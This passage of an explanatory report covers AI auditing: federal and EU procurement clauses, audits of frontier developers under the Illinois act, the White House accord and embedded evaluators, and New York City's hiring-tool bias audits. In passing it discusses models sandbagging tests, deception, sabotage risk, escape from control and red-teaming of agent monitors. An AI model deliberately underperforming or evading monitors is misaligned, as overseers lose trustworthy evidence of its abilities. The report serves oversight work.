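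Another problem is that the directive requires departments to test data for "unintended data biases" but, as Zick and colleagues point out, doesn't say what would count as a sufficient test. Publication can partly compensate for this, because outsiders may notice what the expert missed. But the people who had created or used such checklists told the researchers that governments shared relatively little.

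### The rules for US federal buyers

Two OMB memos from April 2025 set the general rules for federal agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it, including the problem of vendor dependence. M-25-22 replaced a Biden-era memo on AI purchasing. It sets requirements for the whole life of a purchase, from identifying risks and market research to monitoring performance and closing out the contract, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. In May 2026, the OECD's catalogue of AI policies still described the memo as guidance for federal agencies, in an entry titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026).

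M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. According to National Law Review's summary, agencies must ensure human oversight of such systems, offer remedies or appeals to the people affected, and pause any use that falls short of the minimum practices. Agencies can waive these practices, but they must report the waivers publicly and justify them.

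How much the rules require in practice depends on how agencies classify their systems and how freely they grant exceptions. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category needing closer scrutiny, according to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. In October the Department of Homeland Security adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. The provision quickly alarmed experts, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

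A 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists what an agency may request from a vendor under OMB's follow-up memo of December 2025, including system-level prompts, the use of red-teaming and the results of bias evaluations. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon issued its own guidance for AI purchases in October 2026 to support the administration's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives.

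The most detailed terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many federal agencies. After drafts in March and June 2026, it released the final text of a contract clause on language models at the end of September. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that can apply before the agency completes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow.

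According to the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools. It overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use a click-through agreement to take away the government's rights. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) examines the clause from the point of view of a private buyer who might copy it. Several of the rights in the clause bear directly on auditing.

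| What the government gets | Where the right is limited |
|---|---|
| It may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it | The contractor need only make "best efforts" to supply the tools |
| The contractor must report material changes that degrade performance or weaken safeguards within seven days | The period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so this is not advance warning |
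| It gets at least 30 days to test a new major version before the old one goes, or 15 for a minor version | The contractor need only make "reasonable efforts", and may not control when another company retires a model |
| It gets a summary of an AI agent's recorded actions, sources and human reviewers' access | The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records |

Zava advises buyers to try out each right during a pilot, because a right to test is of little use to a buyer that has no tests of its own.

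The clause is less clear about the criteria for those tests. The government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said this last term could mean very different things to different people, while Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse than earlier drafts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports both reactions. McSherry's criticism matters for auditing because a vendor can't check its model in advance against a standard that the buyer defines later.

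### The EU's model clauses

European public buyers can use model contractual clauses for AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the first drafts in 2023, building on terms that the city of Amsterdam had developed. The group revised the clauses in March 2025 to match the final AI Act. The full version is for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems.

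The full version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises the vendor makes to the buyer, covering risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The vendor also agrees to cooperate with audits and to help the buyer explain how the system reached a particular result. The buyer can therefore enforce these duties under the contract, without waiting for a regulator.

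The clauses are voluntary and bind a vendor only if the buyer puts them into a contract. They are an annex to a main agreement and do not cover matters such as payment, liability and acceptance, so a buyer who wants an acceptance test must write its terms separately.

### How AI gets in without a review

All these checks work only if somebody knows that a purchase is taking place and that it involves AI. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. Their nineteen interviews can't establish how often this happens nationally, partly because they recruited through personal contacts and large cities were overrepresented. But the employees they interviewed described in detail how cities acquire AI this way, and Zick and colleagues independently found some of the same routes.

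Whether a public body checks an AI system before buying it most often depends on the price. Below a set amount, an employee can often buy a tool with a government purchasing card, and a free tool may not count as a purchase at all. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service that had no proper consent process for the data it collected, which risked exposing residents' information. Vendors also give products away, as Palantir did when it donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. The price of an AI system is a poor guide to the harm it can do, so spending limits suit AI less well than they suit pencils, where a small purchase carries a small risk. Zick and colleagues describe a parking study that used cameras and AI in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. It covered a single city square, so it cost too little to trigger the full process.

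Cities also "piggyback" by adopting a contract another government has already negotiated. This saves time, but they often accept the terms without adding any about AI.

Public bodies also acquire AI in products they did not buy as AI. One government acquired software to help caseworkers assess welfare claims and only later found that an AI component set the order of the cases. Vendors may also add AI features to software that a city already uses. Employees in several cities struggled to switch off AI functions in essential office software, although one city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. GSA's clause partly addresses this problem for federal buyers by covering AI-enabled productivity tools, but someone still has to decide whether the model is a "material feature".

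Procurement checks don't apply when a government builds its own system. A government attorney told Zick and colleagues that this was a significant obstacle for the Forum's checklist in Brazil, where in-house teams build most government AI products.

The obvious remedy is to require a review whenever a tool uses AI, whatever its price. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which could also cover free and cheap tools. It worked best where a city already sent every purchase through one system. One employee said this made the city "pretty confident" of catching any AI. Zick and colleagues would require at least a brief check of every AI system, if only to confirm that the risk is low. That check has to be very short, because a full assessment of every writing assistant would probably overwhelm the few people able to do one.

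### Can buyers really audit vendors?

Many public buyers lack the skill to judge a vendor's evidence and the bargaining power to get it. The interviews support both claims. A privacy specialist in a large city said that her department asked for statistical measures of performance but did not know what value would be good enough. Vendors tested their products on their own private datasets, so even an expert could not easily compare the products. Many vendors also refused when a city asked them to complete a fact sheet or answer questions about AI in a tender, often citing intellectual property. Some would not give accuracy by demographic group or say whether they would train their models on the city's data.

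The researchers did not interview any vendors, who might have given other reasons for refusing. Some vendors did cooperate. One company disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

Supporters of shared templates reply that cities don't have to solve these problems alone. A small city can use the GovAI Coalition's questions and contract terms without hiring a specialist to write them, and a vendor that gets the same form from many customers has more reason to complete it. Most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them, which is sensible for each city but makes the forms vendors receive less uniform. Buyers using a template must also still judge whether a vendor's answers are adequate. The cities wanted somebody to vet products for them, perhaps through certification,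 which would again raise the question of who chooses and pays the certifier. Some national governments have expert units that help other agencies with purchases. These units have coped so far because they handle only a few AI systems a year, and Zick and colleagues doubt that this approach will scale.

Joint purchasing gives public bodies bargaining power that shared paperwork alone does not. In October 2026 GSA announced a deal with Anthropic that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). GSA's clause is better evidence of what a very large buyer can obtain, because a discount does not give the buyer a right to audit. GSA kept its right to test the models, but even it had to compromise on which companies the clause covers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't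 fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the June draft. That draft would have imposed duties on the whole supply chain of a language model, as *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains, while the final version reaches only subcontractors that handle government data.

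A city has much less bargaining power than the US General Services Administration. It could benefit from using a contract that a larger buyer has negotiated if the terms are strong, but it would also inherit any weak terms. Joint purchasing therefore helps auditing only if the first buyer insists on audit rights and later buyers have someone who can use them.

The objection seems right about a small city acting alone, and shared templates answer only part of it. But some of the weakness lies inside the city. In several cities, the people who ran AI reviews could not stop a purchase, and the cities went ahead with products that failed their own standards. In a city where the review was compulsory, an IT director asked a vendor for basic performance figures, was told they were "proprietary" and turned the product down. She needed only the authority to refuse and a city that could manage without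 the product, not the ability to interpret the figures.

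## Audits of frontier AI developers

A public buyer can test a language model on its own cases before signing a contract, but it can't see what the developer's pre-release tests found or whether the developer kept the safety promises on its website. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly answered those questions themselves. Outsiders gained a larger role in 2026, when Illinois passed the first US state law requiring outside audits of these companies, six companies promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

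### The model, the safeguards and the company

Auditors of a frontier developer can examine what a model can do and how it behaves, whether the safeguards around it work, or whether the company follows its own safety rules.

Evaluators test a model by setting it tasks, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and by looking for behaviour such as deception. They learn more about the worst case if the developer also supplies a version without the usual restrictions, because users may later find a way round them.

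Auditors can't always judge a model's risk by testing the model alone. A model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk behind strong safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring that catches misuse, and security that prevents theft of the model's weights. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still do harm once somebody builds it into an agent that carries out long chains of actions.

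To check whether a company follows its own rules, an auditor might read the file on a release decision and ask staff whether anyone skipped a required test. A company with weak rules could pass this kind of audit and still release a dangerous model.

Internal teams work on all three questions. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that reviewed reports on capabilities and safeguards, although the company's leaders could decide without it. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved training and release decisions and oversaw the company's safety policy. Neither arrangement is an internal audit function, because someone who approves a release is poorly placed to audit it afterwards.

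Government institutes mostly test models and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have run pilots with developers. CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course, Increasing Oversight of AI* describes a newer agreement under which CAISI tests frontier models before release. The UK institute and Anthropic have tried secure hardware that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

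METR and Apollo Research are the best-known outside evaluators. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits of a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. Each has the necessary expertise but competes with the company it is assessing.

Most of these assessments have the same limits. Developers take part voluntarily, the contracts are usually confidential, and each assessment describes a system at one moment. Evaluators also rely on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They examine models far more often than they examine a company's safeguards or decision-making.

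### A plan for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an audit of a single system can miss risks that arise elsewhere in the company. A company might submit its well-behaved public chatbot while its own researchers use a more capable model with wider permissions. It might loosen a filter after the audit, or combine safe components into an unsafe product. It might also secure its public interface but leave its research computers poorly protected. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

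An auditor should examine the models, the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files
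- failures of information security, such as theft of a model's weights
- harm that grows out of people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

The researchers compared this list with the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. The researchers leave out slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills that people stop practising.

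For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The confidence the result deserves would depend on the depth of the audit, which the researchers divide into four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
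| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, test logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
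| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a level 2 audit, the auditor could add that it had rerun a sample of the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor stops assuming that the company is honest only at the top two levels.

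The researchers recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment. They gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for the top two levels, but called both dates uncertain. The cost figures are also loose estimates.

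An auditor with deep access could leak secrets, so the proposal borrows a practice from company mergers, in which a small team reads confidential files in an isolated "clean room". The company should also be unable to watch the auditor's tests, or it could train its models to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

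The researchers want auditors' fees not to depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient for independence, because an auditor may still hope for future work. They called for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company, and at level 3 they would require the money to come from another source. A lead auditor should hold no shares in the company. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, because so many experts have worked at these companies that a total ban might leave too few auditors. Some professions treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

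The proposal is detailed but still mostly untested, and some of its contributors work for organizations that could gain work if frontier audits became standard. These include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and UL Solutions, which sells product testing and certification. The argument that narrow tests can mislead holds or fails regardless of who makes it, but the contributors' interest is a reason for more caution about how much auditing the proposal recommends.

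### What companies had promised by the end of 2025

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

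Two of the criteria concerned audits.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit or review |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, Magic, Naver and Nvidia also scored 0% on internal audit, bringing the total to seven of the twelve companies. Microsoft scored highest because it placed its framework under its general internal audit, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those auditors would assess AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

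G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, made the strongest promise of outside review, committing to a yearly external audit of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had held a required meeting without judging whether the meeting reached a sensible decision. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed its framework as a whole.

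No company committed itself to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. All twelve scored 0% on that criterion.

A low score does not prove bad practice, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involved judgement, and two of the researchers, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, contributed to the auditing proposal as well, so the two works are not entirely independent. But the study shows that many of these policies are difficult to audit against. An auditor can hardly find that a company broke a rule when the policy says that the company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate".

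### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but its audit requirement begins a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, details the audit process.

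1. The developer works out whether the law covers it. The audit duty applies if the company trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.
2. From 1 January 2028, the developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
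3. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.
4. The auditor receives all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer may make the auditor read the material on its premises and may forbid copying.
5. The auditor writes a signed report. It must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
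6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. The act doesn't license auditors or create a body to recheck their work.

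It also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, that phrase refers to an established set of rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet, so the first auditors will have much freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Even the attorney general normally receives the redacted version. A company could therefore redact an embarrassing passage on security grounds, and the state might struggle to tell whether the reason was genuine.

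The audit covers the framework, the public reports on new models, the company's assessments of risk from its internal use of models, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover the act's separate rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers. The company writes most of the audit criteria itself, since the act lists the subjects a framework must address but doesn't set how strict it must be. A developer with a vague framework could therefore get a clean report more easily than one with demanding rules.

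Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A developer that fails to get an audit risks a civil penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and at $3 million for each repeat. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost about $1 million too, so the first fine alone gives a company little financial reason to buy a thorough audit. A company would probably worry more about the publicity and the higher penalty for a second violation.

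California and New York had laws on frontier AI developers before Illinois passed its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as versions of one template.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Yearly revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
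| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100-person threshold | More than 50 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California and New York rely on developers to assess their own risks and publish the results, while Illinois also requires an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also finds no such requirement in the two earlier laws. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. The suggestion is reasonable, but all three firms sell compliance advice, and trial audits would create work for lawyers and auditors.

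The three laws focus on catastrophe, so they leave out some risks that concern users, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The compute threshold measures how much computation a company used to train a model, not what the model can do. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with computation below the threshold, its framework doesn't have to cover that model, even if the company remains subject to the act.

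### Voluntary testing by the federal government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models before release. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA also sets up a process through which developers can submit those models, so that they can fix any flaws before the public gets access.

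Trump's AI safety order asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release and directs agencies to develop tests of models' cyber abilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the reduction as a victory for the AI industry. Companies can decline, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no power to approve or block a release.

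Government testers have one clear advantage over a hired auditor because the developer neither selects nor pays them. But Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the order as a policy for cybersecurity and national security, not for AI safety in general. The order gives no role to CAISI, the institute that already tests frontier models, and the Commerce Department declined to explain why, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

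The public also can't see the criteria. In August the White House discussed its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the secrecy displeased smaller developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates on 9 September, asked the president to release the framework and develop it openly.

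Some of the tests should arguably stay secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a known test and an attacker could learn what the government fears most. That doesn't justify hiding the general criteria, the procedure or the list of participating companies. If those were hidden, a buyer would learn very little from a statement that a model has been through federal review.

### The White House accord

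On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan for internal controls, people with the authority to oversee them, outside evaluation and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. The administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start".

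The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee that reviews compliance.

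Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor might check. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor helps expose weak standards, but not if the auditor helps write the standards it will later check.

The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety". That could mean continuous access to unreleased models, or a short review of documents once a year. The published deadlines also include no criteria for which firms are qualified to do the work or who will see their findings. A company could probably technically keep its promise with an audit at level 1 or below.

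### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further with some evaluators. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners a regulator stations inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

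OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
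| Publication | No company veto | Independent |
| Company's rights over the text | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

Embedded staff can notice things that an interface or a folder of documents would not reveal, such as a new model that people have started using internally or a safety check that nobody takes seriously. The right to publish matters just as much, because Anthropic can't suppress a critical report by METR, whereas HireVue could present its auditor's findings in its own words. By the end of 2025, no company had promised this much in its safety framework.

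Some evidence suggests that evaluators use this freedom. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

### Do these arrangements amount to independent audits?

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Examiners work inside the bank, as METR's staff work inside Anthropic, but they answer to a regulator that the bank did not choose and can't dismiss, and that can order the bank to change. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

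The evaluator must also check something specific for these arrangements to count as audits. METR is auditing Anthropic when it tests the company's claim that a model is unlikely to sabotage its work and reports whether the evidence supports that claim. If METR's staff instead explore the company's systems and write up whatever interests them, they are doing research, which may be more valuable, but a customer can't learn from it whether Anthropic met a standard.

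OpenAI's four assessors have separate scopes, which may leave gaps between them. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues would put a lead auditor in charge of the whole engagement. Delays could also matter, because a finding published after a launch can't influence the decision to launch.

METR and the others seem to be hired auditors with unusually good terms, at least when they test a stated claim. They have more editorial freedom from the company than most hired auditors, but they lack the independence that comes from being appointed by an outside party or having a legal right of access.

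Nobody has defined a qualified auditor. The Illinois act requires auditors to be competent but doesn't specify who judges this, and the accord's published deadlines don't address the question. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. OpenAI has also published extracts from its testing agreements. The standard and the extracts will help buyers and regulators compare evaluations. But evaluators have an interest in standards they can easily meet, so a standard from their own forum can't replace outside accreditation.

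A more serious weakness is that these audits are voluntary. The companies that most need an audit have the least reason to agree to one, and a company under commercial pressure can reduce the access it gives auditors. Embedded evaluators have the same problem because companies also choose whether to host them. Only the Illinois act requires an audit, and that requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

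Audit methods may also lag behind the models. A test that worked on last year's model may miss an ability in the current one, since some models may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". An auditor needs access to the model's internals to check for sandbagging properly, and Brundage and colleagues don't expect a level 1 audit to catch it. Embedded access helps more with this problem than with the other two, because evaluators can examine new versions as they appear and adjust their tests.

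Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly audits for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, a fresh review for each major release, and continuous monitoring of how models behave in use. On that reasoning, the yearly Illinois audit is frequent enough to check whether a company follows its rules but would be too infrequent to assess the models themselves. An embedded evaluator could cover the models between audits, as long as the company continues to give it access.

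## Mandatory bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City has required yearly audits of some hiring software since 2023. The company that needs the audit hires the auditor, as under the Illinois act. Researchers have since collected and checked the published audits, and the New York State Comptroller has audited the city agency that enforces the law. Their findings are the fullest record so far of what happens when a law makes companies buy audits of AI they already use.

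New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law took effect in January 2023, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July of that year.

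### Who has which duty

| Actor | What it does | Where its duty or power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Builds the tool and leases it to employers | Has no duties under the law |
| Employer or employment agency | Obtains the audit, publishes a summary, notifies candidates | Decides for itself whether its tool is covered |
| Hired auditor | Compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity | Has no guaranteed access to the tool or its data |
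| DCWP | Enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Can't penalise a biased result under this law |
| State comptroller | Audits DCWP's enforcement | Makes recommendations that DCWP may decline |

The city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere, as Wright and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer therefore has to get an audit of software whose code and training data it usually can't see, and its auditor often can't see them either.

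Local Law 144 sets no limit on how differently a tool may treat two groups. A tool that rejects nearly every Black applicant can stay in use under the law as long as the employer publishes the figures. Other laws, enforced by the city's Commission on Human Rights and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), may forbid it. Local Law 144 relies on publicity, which in theory leads job seekers to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers and vendors to switch to fairer ones. But applicants have few options. The notice tells them they can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless a different law, such as one on disability, requires it.

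### What the auditor calculates

For tools that select candidates, for instance by moving them to the next stage, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selected. For tools that score candidates, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median for the full sample. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. Auditors repeat the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

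An impact ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule. The EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it. Employers and vendors still aim for at least 0.8 because a lower ratio can attract scrutiny.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If another 30 people applied without stating their sex and 10 of them advanced, the audit would leave them out of the calculation, even though including them could change the result.

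| Who the 30 unknown applicants were | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women | 50% | 38% | 0.77 |
| All men | 46% | 40% | 0.87 |

The uncertainty is greater if the audit doesn't report how many of the unknown applicants advanced. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate is between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For the women in the example, the rate is between 31% and 54%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be from 0.62 to 1.08.

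Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula to real audits. Of these, 83% reported missing information on sex or race for some applicants. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers don't expect the worst case to occur, since it puts every unknown applicant in the same group. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

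An impact ratio is also hard to interpret without the number of applicants, because selection rates can differ by chance. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap between 50% and 40% is not statistically significant. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still appear about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16). If the true rates were 50% and 40%, the auditor would need about 390 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, by contrast, even a gap between 50% and 48% would be very unlikely to arise by chance, although the ratio of 0.96 easily satisfies the four-fifths rule.

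The scoring rate can also hide disparities among the top scorers, which matters because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, but the 20 highest scorers are 18 men and 2 women. The published impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only those 20 people, women advance at one-ninth the rate of men. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, warned before enforcement began that the median measure could miss such differences. They found that comparing the groups' average scores, as an earlier draft of the rules did, could miss them too. They worked at Holistic AI, which became one of the busiest auditors under the law, so at least one firm knew the limits of the figures it would publish.

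### The definition lets employers decide

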